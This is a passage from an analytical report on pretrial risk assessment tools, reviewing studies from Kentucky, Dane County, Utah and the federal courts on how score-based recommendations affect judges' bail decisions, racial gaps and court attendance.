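Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the state's points table did not change. The same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, so Albright excluded those offenses. Judges decided by phone within a few minutes and could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

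Before the law, judges released 31 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that share by 15 percentage points, or about half, measured against the trend for high-risk defendants. The increase was just as large for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, 66 percent of whom avoided money bail even before the law. Judges would have learned almost nothing from being told that these people were low risk, so better information probably doesn't explain the increase.

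For a closer comparison, Albright looked at defendants on either side of the high-risk line, which fell between scores of 13 and 14. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often judges granted release without money bail to defendants just below each line than to those just above it.

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Line between moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 |
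| Line between low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 |

Even before the law, defendants just below the high-risk line avoided money bail more often than those just above it. Judges heard that their risk was "moderate" rather than "high", and about 40 percent of them had a felony conviction, compared with 60 percent of those just above the line. Both advantages continued after the law, so the growth in the gap, about 6.2 percentage points, measures the effect of the recommendation. Since 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, this is an increase of about 40 percent.

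That figure is probably a little too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before. Defendants on both sides of the line between low and moderate risk got the same recommendation, so a change in the gap between them should reflect greater use of the risk levels. The gap in lenient decisions grew from 7.9 percentage points before the law to 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for this, Albright's April 2025 paper estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent, for defendants near the line where the recommendation changed. McKay, writing about a September 2024 draft, reported a higher figure of 50 percent for defendants just below that line.

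The estimate relies on less than three months of data from before the law, so the earlier gaps are imprecise. It also doesn't prove that blame was the reason. The recommendation was part of a statute, and judges had to explain any departure from it, so some may have followed it only to obey the law or avoid extra effort. A county's decision-making framework has less authority than a statute and might have a smaller effect.

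Research outside bail supports the view that recommendations themselves influence decisions. In a sentencing study that Albright cites, mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence changed the sentences judges imposed. Another study found that US immigration authorities released half as many detainees after their tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

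### Why the 2011 law freed so few people

The law's effect on jail was much smaller than its effect on money bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that releasing every low-risk and moderate-risk defendant, as the law recommended, would have raised their release rate by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63 to 67 percent. Within a couple of years it had fallen below its pre-law level.

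Albright's 15-point figure for avoiding money bail is compatible with this four-point rise in release from jail. Many defendants had already been paying their bail and going home, so the law saved them money without changing whether they were released.

Judges also continued to override the recommendation in most cases. The median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to 37 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent, and others to almost none. The published estimates imply that about seven in ten defendants with a score of 13, near the high-risk line, still had to post money or stay in jail.

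Judges resisted partly because the legislature asked for a very large change. The law recommended leniency for scores below 14, which covered 90 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The tool's predictions would have been the same with either cutoff, so the choice between them was a policy decision about how many people should have to pay.

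It is less clear why the increase in release faded. A similar increase in Travis County, Texas, lasted no more than two months. Stevenson and Doleac think elections are part of the reason, because voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but rarely notice a needless detention. They contrast Kentucky, which elects its judges, with New Jersey, where governors who supported bail reform appointed them and jail populations fell sharply. But New Jersey also overhauled its bail system, so the comparison can't show how much the method of choosing judges mattered.

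Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research from several fields and conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also find little evidence on when overriding a tool makes a decision better or worse.

### Release without asking a judge

Between 2013 and 2017, Kentucky phased in automatic release on recognizance (described in the first section), which took the decision away from judges when defendants had low risk scores and minor charges such as shoplifting. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compared eligible and ineligible defendants in the same county before and after the program began.

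| Outcome for eligible defendants | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Released on recognizance | +50 |
| Released within one day | +13.7 |
| Missed court | +3.3 |
| New arrest before trial | +0.7 (not statistically significant) |

The share released on recognizance more than tripled, a far larger change than the 2011 law produced. Total hours in jail fell by 43 percent, although 76 percent of the group had already been leaving jail within a day. For each additional person who missed court, the group spent a combined 26 fewer days in jail.

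Counties had handled these cases differently before the program, so Albright could estimate separately the effects of replacing unsecured bonds and money bail with automatic release. Replacing unsecured bonds had little effect on court attendance or arrests, but people got out faster because staff no longer had to reach a judge. The threat of a bill for missing court therefore seems to have made little difference to these defendants, perhaps because courts often fail to collect such debts.

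Replacing money bail had larger benefits and larger harms. Of the people who no longer had to pay, 47 percent got out within a day when they otherwise would not have, even though typical bail was only hundreds of dollars. Among those who would have attended court under money bail, 12 percent missed a court date. Among those who would not have been arrested again under money bail, 4.6 percent were, although whether that increase is statistically significant depends on the method. Dividing 47 by 4.6 gives about ten people spared a longer stay in jail for each additional arrest.

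Some defendants would have stayed in jail under money bail, where they couldn't miss court, so part of the 12 percent increase comes from letting them out. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well the prospect of losing money motivates people to attend. The results also apply only to people with minor charges and low scores, and a county that extended automatic release to riskier defendants might see more missed dates and arrests.

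### Whether judges override more often for Black defendants

Judges who are free to ignore a recommendation may do so more often for some groups. A 2019 study of Kentucky, described in The Intercept (2020), found that judges were more likely to set cash bail for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges seemed to read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. That explanation is plausible, since risk information had opposite effects for a richer and a poorer man in the sentencing experiment described in the previous section.

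But a statewide gap could also arise even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. In a hypothetical example, one judge follows the recommendation in 60 percent of cases and another in 30 percent, regardless of race.

| | Lenient judge (follows 60%) | Strict judge (follows 30%) | Recommendation followed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 80 | 20 | 54% |
| Black defendants | 20 | 80 | 36% |

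Black defendants in this example do worse because more of them appear before the strict judge. Training judges to read the label consistently would not help them, but getting the strict judge to follow the recommendation more often would. Kentucky's judges varied even more than the two in this example, so where defendants lived could account for some of the actual gap there.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

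A judge may have good reasons to depart from a recommendation, since a tool can't account for a threat to a witness or a relative's promise to drive the defendant to court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether such departures help. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city that adopted a pretrial tool early, in the mid-2000s.

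The city's tool gave each defendant two scores from one to six, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored six for new arrests, about 16 percent of cases. Judges generally decided before the hearing, using a written report that included the scores, the recommendation, the charges and sometimes a pretrial officer's concerns. The hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. Judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

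Some overrides reflect only a judge's general preference for releasing more or fewer people. To remove the effect of that preference, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are rearrested. If releasing the 80 with the lowest scores would have led to only 11 such failures, the judge's choices led to three more failures with the same number of people released.

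Some of the 80 lowest-scoring people would be ones the judge had jailed. The researchers used the line-extending method described earlier for New York to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. The method worked here because this city's judges also rotated through shifts.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the later journal version of their paper reports the same figure. On average, judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges' worse performance therefore doesn't seem to come from caring more about serious crime.

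A more striking but less certain claim is that 69 percent of judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released missed court or had a new arrest. The researchers estimated that the rate would have been 14.7 percent if judges had released everyone. These figures imply a rate of only about 9 percent for the defendants who stayed in jail, which would mean that judges jailed lower-risk people than they released. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 15.7 percent, the rate for jailed defendants would be about 15 percent, close to the rate for those released.

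The comparison with the algorithm also relies on estimates for people in jail, but the result was similar when the researchers varied the method. In a more cautious version, they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used worst-case and best-case assumptions beyond that. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What set the better judges apart

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges' experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict their performance. Former police officers were 25 points less likely to be among the better judges, but with so many traits tested, one weak association could easily be due to chance. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Performance was fairly consistent over time, which suggests that the differences between judges were more than luck.

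Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups to find out what the better judges did differently. The better group included any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so it probably contains some who did worse. As a group, these judges still reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, while the others increased it by 3.5 points.

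The better and weaker judges used the facts in the tool in almost the same way but differed in how they used information the tool left out. The weaker judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone or an out-of-state address, neither of which was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more lenient than the better judges when an officer had noted a specific danger or the charge involved violence against an adult, which were better predictors. In a survey about deciding whether to set money bail, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

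The two groups also set different conditions for defendants with the same risk score.

| Condition | Better judges compared with the others, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Money bail | −9.9 |
| Pretrial supervision | +12.8 |
| Drug or alcohol conditions | +9.3 |
| No contact with a victim | +7.2 |

The researchers interpret the results as differences in judges' skill at predicting misconduct. But some of the better judges' success may have come from the release conditions they ordered, such as supervision or treatment. If those conditions helped people attend court and stay out of trouble, a judge who ordered them more often would have a better record even without being better at choosing whom to release. Other judges could adopt that practice more easily than they could learn to make better predictions.

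About a third of all judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would therefore improve most decisions in this city but worsen those of its best judges.

### After a shocking case and before an election

Pressure on judges can change their release decisions even when defendants' risk is the same. One study examined judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent offense while on pretrial release. Usually, a different judge had released that person. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, release rates returned to normal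 by the fourth shift.

Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the extra detention appears to have had little benefit.

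This fits the blame model, because releasing a defendant against a tool's advice is riskiest for a judge when voters are paying attention. It doesn't prove the model, because research cited by Stevenson and Doleac shows that judges also give harsher sentences as elections approach. The result suggests that how often judges follow a tool is a poor measure of how well they use it. Compliance could rise in an election year because judges fear voters, and a county could easily mistake that for better judgment.

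### Whether judges already follow simple rules

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the argument, made by some defenders of judicial discretion, that a formula can't capture what a judge considers. It uses 22,361 cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025, mostly more serious misdemeanors that required a bail hearing. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which needs no money up front, and a secured bond.

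For each magistrate, the researchers built decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. They first set aside the cases that none of a magistrate's good trees could predict, between 2 and 33 percent of the total. Trees at most five questions deep correctly predicted at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

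That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would be right just as often. Excluding the hardest cases also raises the measured accuracy. If a third of a magistrate's cases were excluded, a tree that was 85 percent accurate on the rest would explain only 57 percent of that magistrate's decisions.

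The researchers read the records for a sample of the excluded cases. Every case in the sample involved a recording error, charges outside Harris County, or details that the magistrate had mentioned but the data did not include. Information that a formula misses because it is not in the data can therefore matter a great deal in individual cases, as it did for the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

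The study's more useful finding is that magistrates often decided similar cases differently. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 percent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. One pair disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Some magistrates granted personal bonds to people with pending felony charges, which raise a defendant's PSA scores, because they reasoned that the open case would ensure punishment for any new offense.

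A shared recommendation could reduce these differences if magistrates followed it, but agreement alone would not make their decisions better. Manchanda and colleagues predicted magistrates' decisions but not defendants' later behavior, so their results can't show which magistrate's approach the others should adopt.

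## Whether racial gaps changed after the tools were adopted

To find out whether a tool changed the racial gap in bail or detention, researchers need to know what judges would have done without it. Comparing the years before and after adoption is unreliable because counties tend to introduce tools along with other reforms. Around the time Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), it cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, expanded text message reminders and made more use of citations in place of arrests. But the county also ran an experiment in which the court saw the PSA in only half of its hearings, which could separate the PSA's effect from that of the other changes.

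Racial disparity was one of Dane County's main reasons for reform. Campaigners cited figures showing that Black people made up 48 percent of those in jail but 5 or 6 percent of residents. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024), council members wanted a tool backed by evidence but knew that it might have mixed or inequitable results locally.

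### How Dane County ran its experiment

The trial covered hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and Harvard's Access to Justice Lab followed the cases for two years. According to the interim report by Greiner and colleagues, staff calculated PSA scores for every eligible defendant who was still in custody. If the case number was even, staff gave a printout to the prosecutor, the defense lawyer and the commissioner (the judicial officer who holds first hearings). If it was odd, the software blocked printing. Case numbers were unrelated to the defendant or the charge, and the county's other reforms affected both groups, so the groups should have differed only in the printout.

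The printout listed the scores, the record they were based on and the recommendation from the county's decision-making framework, so the trial tested all of these together. Hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner often asked the lawyers to explain why their proposals differed from the recommendation.

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of cases. He told the researchers that he looked first at the failure to appear (FTA) score and past missed hearings, then at pending cases and the new criminal activity (NCA) score. He gave less weight to the framework because he doubted it was based on evidence. But he called the PSA "the best tool I have" and told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court, new crime or jail time.

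Hanson also said that as he grew familiar with the PSA, he could partly guess the scores in cases without a printout. Because the county assigned printouts by case, not by defendant, someone arrested twice could appear before him once with a printout and once without. Both problems would make decisions in the two halves more alike, so the trial may understate how much the PSA would change decisions in a court that had never seen it.

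### Bail decisions changed, but outcomes did not

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the PSA-DMF printout moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. Defendants with high scores got cash bail more often, and those with low scores got it less often.

| | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
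| Signature bond (no money up front) | 45 | 58 |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30 | 19 |
| Higher cash bail | 25 | 23 |

Most of the shift was from signature bonds to small amounts of cash bail. The increase in higher cash bail was not statistically significant.

The PSA did not significantly change racial fairness, new criminal activity, new violent activity, missed court dates or days in jail before the case ended. New criminal activity, for example, occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent of cases without it. The PSA did no measurable harm, but it did not bring the improvements the county had hoped for.

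The finding on racial fairness is weaker than it sounds. The final summary gives no figures for it, and the interim report relied mostly on error rates. Greiner and colleagues took each possible cutoff on a PSA scale and counted everyone at or above it as a predicted failure, then compared false positive rates with and without the printout, separately for Black and white defendants. Because the printout couldn't change anyone's score, it could change these rates only by changing who missed court or had a new arrest, and it had little effect on either. The test could easily have shown no effect even if the printout had led Hanson to set cash bail for many more Black defendants.

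Comparing the bail decisions themselves is a better test. *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) describes another analysis of the early Dane County data, which found that the PSA's effect on the choice between a signature bond and cash bail did not differ between white and non-white men. This result is more reassuring, although the analysis combined all non-white men into one group.

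The interim data were also too limited to rule out changes that might matter. In the first 2,262 arrests, defendants spent an average of 52 days in jail with the PSA and 55.7 without it. The true effect could have been from 10.5 fewer days to 2.9 more. The final analysis covered 30 months of cases instead of 12, so its finding of no effect is more reliable.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that county staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final results came out.

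### Two explanations for the lack of effect

Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why outcomes did not improve, but stress that neither is certain. One is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, the share who missed court rose only modestly as the FTA score increased.

The researchers also estimated that cash bail had little effect on how defendants behaved. Only about 5 percent would miss court or be arrested again on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail. The rest would behave the same either way. That 5 percent may include some people who, as in Kentucky, could not miss court because they stayed in jail.

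If that estimate is right, the trial had little chance of finding an effect. Suppose 1,000 defendants have an NCA score of five, and the printout leads the commissioner to set cash bail for 130 more of them. If cash bail changes the behavior of 5 percent of those 130, the county prevents six or seven failures, which lowers the failure rate by less than one percentage point. A change that small would be hard to detect in a county that held about 2,200 eligible hearings in the trial's first year. A more accurate tool would not have helped much, because the decision it guided would still have had little influence on what defendants did.

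This second explanation does not account for jail time, which cash bail can affect. A simpler explanation is that the printout changed who got cash bail but hardly changed how many people did. In the interim data, the commissioner set cash bail in 25.2 percent of cases without the printout and 25.6 percent with it.

### If the county had simply followed the PSA

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the interim data to compare the quality of the commissioner's decisions with that of the PSA's. Their 1,891 cases are only part of the full trial, so their results are separate from the final ones.

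They counted two kinds of mistake. The first is when a commissioner gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested again. The second is when a commissioner sets cash bail for someone who would have attended court and avoided arrest on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, which is the selective labels problem again. Random assignment offers a way around it, as in this invented example with 1,000 hearings in each half.

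| | Without the printout | With the printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then failed | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, did not fail | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

Because people were assigned to the two halves at random, both should contain about the same number who would not fail on a signature bond. That number is unknown, but ten more of them got signature bonds with a printout, so ten fewer must have been given cash bail needlessly. In this example, the printout prevented ten mistakes of each kind.

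In Dane County, the printout did not reduce the share of mistaken decisions. The table shows the percentage of cases in each half that received each decision.

| Framework recommended | Commissioner chose | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7 | 17.1 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8 | 18.2 |

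The commissioner's decision differed from the framework's recommendation in about 30 percent of cases where the commissioner had not seen the recommendation, and in 24.5 percent where the commissioner had. In most of these disagreements, the recommendation was harsher than the decision.

The county never let the framework decide a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how it would have performed. The range was still informative because in most cases where the framework and the commissioner disagreed, the commissioner had given a signature bond and the defendant's later conduct was recorded. For missed court and new violent activity, following the framework would have produced significantly more mistakes than the commissioner made, whether or not the commissioner had the printout. In particular, it would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for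 non-white defendants. Replacing the commissioner with a large language model also made decisions worse.

This seems to contradict Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's finding that 90 percent of judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm. Much of the disagreement arises because their study compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same number of people, while in Dane County the framework recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases and the commissioner set it in about 25 percent. A rule that recommends cash bail so much more often will also recommend it needlessly more often, even if its scores rank defendants well.

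Counting mistakes this way also favors leniency. If both kinds of mistake count equally, setting cash bail for a group of defendants reduces the total only when more than half of them would otherwise fail. Few groups are that risky, and even in Kentucky's highest FTA category, 30 percent of released defendants missed court in 2013. By this measure, a commissioner who gave nearly everyone a signature bond might do better than both Hanson and the framework.

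Both findings can therefore be true, because scores may rank people better than most judges do while a local table built on them recommends cash bail too often. Hanson may also have been better than most judges, and he heard from both a prosecutor and a defense lawyer, while prosecutors almost never attended the hearings in the mid-Atlantic city. The framework's threshold matters a great deal for racial gaps. If non-white defendants have higher scores on average, a harsh framework will recommend cash bail for more of them, and a county that persuades its judges to follow it could widen the gap.

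### In Utah, judges were harsher than the tool

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports data from a second experiment, in four Utah counties. The data cover 9,855 cases and include only each person's first arrest during the study. Judges decided without a hearing, using an online file with the charges, the police officer's sworn account and any criminal history they chose to look up. For half of the defendants, the file also included a PSA report. The researchers assigned people, not cases, to the two halves, so a defendant who was arrested again stayed in the same half.

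The PSA report recommended release on recognizance for about two-thirds of defendants, but judges granted it to only 24 percent when they saw the report and 18 percent when they did not. Nearly all of the difference came from cases where the report recommended release. Judges released 28 percent of those defendants when they saw the report and 20 percent when they did not. Where the report recommended something stricter, they released about 15 percent either way.

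The extra leniency did not clearly lead to more crime. Based on the published rates, about 16 percent of defendants had a new arrest or citation within two years without the PSA and 17 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The same tool can therefore shift judges' decisions in different directions, depending on how strict the judges already were and what the local framework recommends. The Utah figures above combine all defendants, 55 percent of whom were not white, so they don't show whether the racial gap changed. An increase in releases could have widened it. Suppose a framework recommends release for 75 percent of white defendants and 55 percent of Black defendants, and seeing that recommendation leads judges to release an additional 8 percent of the people who receive it. The release rate would rise by 6 percentage points for white defendants and 4.4 for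 Black defendants, even though judges responded to the recommendation in the same way for both groups.

### Two decades of federal recommendations

The longest record of a racial gap comes from the federal courts, where officers complete the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA). Lowenkamp and colleagues examined 653,643 cases of Black and non-Hispanic white defendants from October 2004 to March 2024. For each month, they divided the share of Black defendants whom officers recommended for detention by the corresponding share of white defendants. These ratios are based on officers' actual recommendations, unlike the federal simulation described earlier.

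A straight line fitted to the monthly ratios falls from 1.68 to 1.17, meaning that Black defendants were 68 percent more likely than white defendants to get a detention recommendation at the start and 17 percent more likely at the end. The researchers call this a 75 percent fall in disparity because they measure from 1, the ratio at which officers recommend detention at the same rate for both groups, and the excess over 1 fell from 0.68 to 0.17. The ratio itself fell by 30 percent.

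The starting figure also depends on assuming a straight-line trend. When the researchers let the trend change in 2011 and 2014, the ratio started at 1.56, rose to 1.64 by September 2011 and ended at 1.18. By this estimate, the excess over 1 fell by 69 percent, and all of the decline came after the PTRA was in common use.

In October 2011, for the first time, officers completed the PTRA before the hearing for more than half of defendants. The ratio dropped by 0.079 at that point, which was only just statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.157). It then continued to fall by roughly 0.05 a year. In July 2014 the time officers spent on the PTRA began to count toward their official workload, but the level and trend of the ratio did not change significantly.

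The timing fits the idea that the PTRA made officers' recommendations more consistent, but it doesn't show that the tool was the cause. The whole federal system adopted the PTRA together, so there is no comparison group, and its effects can't be separated from those of any other national change around 2011. The researchers looked for similar districts with high and low PTRA use but found no good matches, and they say they cannot draw causal conclusions.

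Lowenkamp helped develop the PTRA, but that is little reason to doubt the counts, which come from case records. It is more of a concern for the choice of turning points, because the team had to decide which months to test. They chose October 2011, when use passed 50 percent, because guidance on introducing new practices treats use by half the staff as a sign of full implementation. But there is no particular reason to expect the racial gap to change in that month. An outside researcher could check the result by searching the whole series for the month where the trend changed most.

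### How a ratio can improve when detention rises

Federal detention rates rose during the same two decades, and the courts now detain more than two-thirds of all defendants. Rising rates can shrink the ratio without any improvement for Black defendants, as these invented figures show.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants recommended for detention | 50% | 70% |
| White defendants recommended for detention | 30% | 60% |
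| Ratio | 1.67 | 1.17 |

The ratio of Black to white detention recommendation rates falls almost exactly as it did in the federal series, but officers now recommend detention more often for both groups. When 60 percent of white defendants get a detention recommendation, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, even if every Black defendant gets one.

*Place Matters* (Skeem, Montoya and Lowenkamp, 2022) compared federal districts using data on 149,816 defendants from 2015 to 2019 and found signs of this effect. Districts that detained more people tended to have smaller racial gaps, with a correlation of −0.41. In about ten districts, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to get a detention recommendation. After the researchers adjusted for local population, most of the widest gaps were in the Northeast and Midwest, and most of the smallest were in the South.

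Lowenkamp and colleagues adjusted for detention rates and types of charge in a further test, and the drop in October 2011 remained. This answers part of the objection, but the main result, the fall from 1.68 to 1.17, is not adjusted for either. The article also gives no separate detention rates for Black and white defendants. Those rates would show whether the gap narrowed because officers recommended release for more Black defendants or detention for more white ones.

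Gaps in officers' recommendations matter because judges usually agree with the recommendations. Skeem and colleagues found that judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 87 percent of cases. The average district's ratio was almost the same for actual detention (1.53) as for recommendations (1.49). They cite their companion study, which attributed 79 percent of the racial gap in recommendations to structural factors, such as pretrial policy's emphasis on criminal history. The PTRA counts criminal history too, so officers who followed it perfectly would probably still recommend detention more often for Black defendants.

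The sharp fall in New Jersey's jail population doesn't necessarily mean that its racial gap narrowed. If a state that jails 6,000 Black people and 3,000 white people cuts both numbers by 40 percent, it will have 3,600 and 1,800 in jail. The number of Black people in jail falls by 2,400, twice the reduction for white people, but the ratio is still two to one. New Jersey also changed its bail rules when it adopted the PSA in 2017, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the PSA from those of the new rules.

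### What 21 studies add up to

Lawson and colleagues searched for studies from 2000 to mid-2023 that tested whether risk assessment tools changed racial or ethnic gaps in legal decisions. They found 21, all from the United States, and 16 of these concerned decisions made before a case was resolved. Of the 21 studies, ten found no effect on the gap, eight found a benefit and three found harm. They concluded that the evidence supports using the tools.

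The reviewers also warned that the research was weak. On a standard scale of study quality, they rated eight of the 21 studies weak, seven moderate and six strong. Many studies did not report the racial gap before the tool was adopted, did not account for other influences on the decision, or covered only some of the people who should have been scored. Four of the ten studies that found no effect had no data from before adoption, so they could not show whether the gap had changed.

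The count of eight beneficial studies is too generous. This table draws on the reviewers' own summaries.

| Place and decision | Quality | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, bail | Strong | Gap narrowed |
| Minnesota, prison programs (simulation) | Strong | Black and American Indian prisoners would benefit most |
| Kentucky, bail | Moderate | Both groups gained, white defendants more |
| US, pretrial release (simulation) | Moderate | Release decisions would improve, more so for white defendants |
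| Oregon, juvenile detention | Weak | Gap narrowed |
| Pennsylvania, juvenile detention | Weak | Similar reductions for Black and white youths |
| Ohio, bail | Weak | More release without money for minority defendants, compared only with their own earlier rate |
| Louisiana, juvenile detention | Weak | About as many Black youths detained as before |

Only three of these results describe a narrower gap or a greater benefit for people who aren't white, and one of them comes from a simulation about prison programs. In Kentucky, more Black defendants avoided money bail after the 2011 law, but the gap between them and white defendants grew. Lawson and colleagues classified another Kentucky study, in which white defendants also gained more, as showing no effect.

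The evidence that the tools widened racial gaps is no stronger. One of the three studies found that white probationers with low scores got longer sentences than similar Black probationers, the opposite of what critics expected. Another found that racial gaps in sentencing barely changed across Virginia but grew in the courts that used the tool most. The third, the only one about bail, found that moderate or high PSA scores in Kentucky raised the odds of money bail more for Black defendants than for white ones, but it had no data from before the PSA was adopted.

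Only two before-and-after studies of adult pretrial tools were rated strong, and their results differed. In Texas, non-white and Hispanic defendants had been 10 percent less likely than white defendants to be released without paying money, and 40 percent more likely to stay in jail. Both gaps narrowed after courts began using a version of Ohio's tool. The benefit may have been brief, since Sloan's later work on Travis County found that the overall increase in release faded within two months. In Indiana, release without money became more common for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them did not change, even though the tool predicted differently by race. This suggests that a flaw in a tool's scores does not always widen the racial gap in decisions.

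A study with a weak quality rating can still offer a fairer comparison than one rated strong. The reviewers rated the early analysis of Dane County's experiment weak, although random assignment deals with the problem that undermines most of the other studies.

Two of the reviewers took a firmer position in *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments* (2024), a UMass Chan Medical School policy brief. They wrote that there is more and stronger evidence for using the tools to reduce disparities than against it. They suggested that one likely reason some studies found no change was poor implementation, with judges not receiving or not using the scores. That may be true in some courts, but it does not explain the result in Dane County, where staff delivered the printouts reliably and the commissioner usually referred to them aloud. His decisions moved toward the recommendations, but the measures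 of racial fairness did not change.

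## Whether the tools change court attendance

When Dane County's commissioner saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), he set bail differently, but defendants missed court about as often as when he hadn't seen it. A score can affect attendance only through a series of steps, and the effect can shrink at each one. The score has to change the judge's decision. That decision has to change the defendant's situation, for example by keeping them in jail, putting their money at stake or requiring check-ins. The new situation then has to affect whether they come to court.

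### From a changed decision to a kept court date

Suppose a score changes the decision for a share s of defendants, and a share r of those defendants would attend court under one decision but not the other. Attendance then changes by s × r.

In Dane County, the printout reduced signature bonds by 13 percentage points among defendants who scored five for new criminal activity. Griffin and colleagues estimated that bail changes the behavior of only about 5 percent of people. At that rate, about 0.65 percent of these defendants (0.13 × 0.05) would attend court when they otherwise would have missed it.

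Even that estimate is probably too high for the whole county. The 13 points apply only to defendants with one score. The 5 percent includes people whom bail would deter from committing a new crime as well as those it would deter from missing court. The calculation also assumes that the defendants whose bail changed respond to bail as much as everyone else, and that every change was from a signature bond to cash bail.

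Some changes raised the use of cash bail and others lowered it, so the net increase in the interim data was 0.4 percentage points. Multiplying that by 5 percent gives 0.02 percentage points, or one extra person attending court in every 5,000 cases.

A tool could still improve attendance by shifting cash bail from people who don't respond to it to people who do. Suppose in every 1,000 cases the tool's printout leads to cash bail for 50 more high-risk defendants and signature bonds for 50 more low-risk ones. If cash bail raises attendance by 10 percentage points in the high-risk group but only 2 points in the low-risk group, five more high-risk defendants attend and one fewer low-risk defendant does. The net gain is only 0.4 percentage points across all cases, even though the tool has sorted people well.

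A difference of 0.65 percentage points is very hard to detect. If 20 percent of defendants normally miss court, a trial would need about 59,000 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, far more than the Dane County trial had.

### Why more releases can mean more missed hearings

People in jail can't miss court on their own, because the jail brings them. A county that releases more people will usually see more missed hearings, even if nobody becomes less reliable. A hypothetical county arrests 1,000 people and at first releases 700, of whom 140 miss court. It then releases another 100.

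| | Released | Missed court | Percent of those released | Percent of those arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 700 | 140 | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Extra 100 miss court at the same rate | 800 | 160 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Extra 100 are more reliable (10 percent miss) | 800 | 150 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
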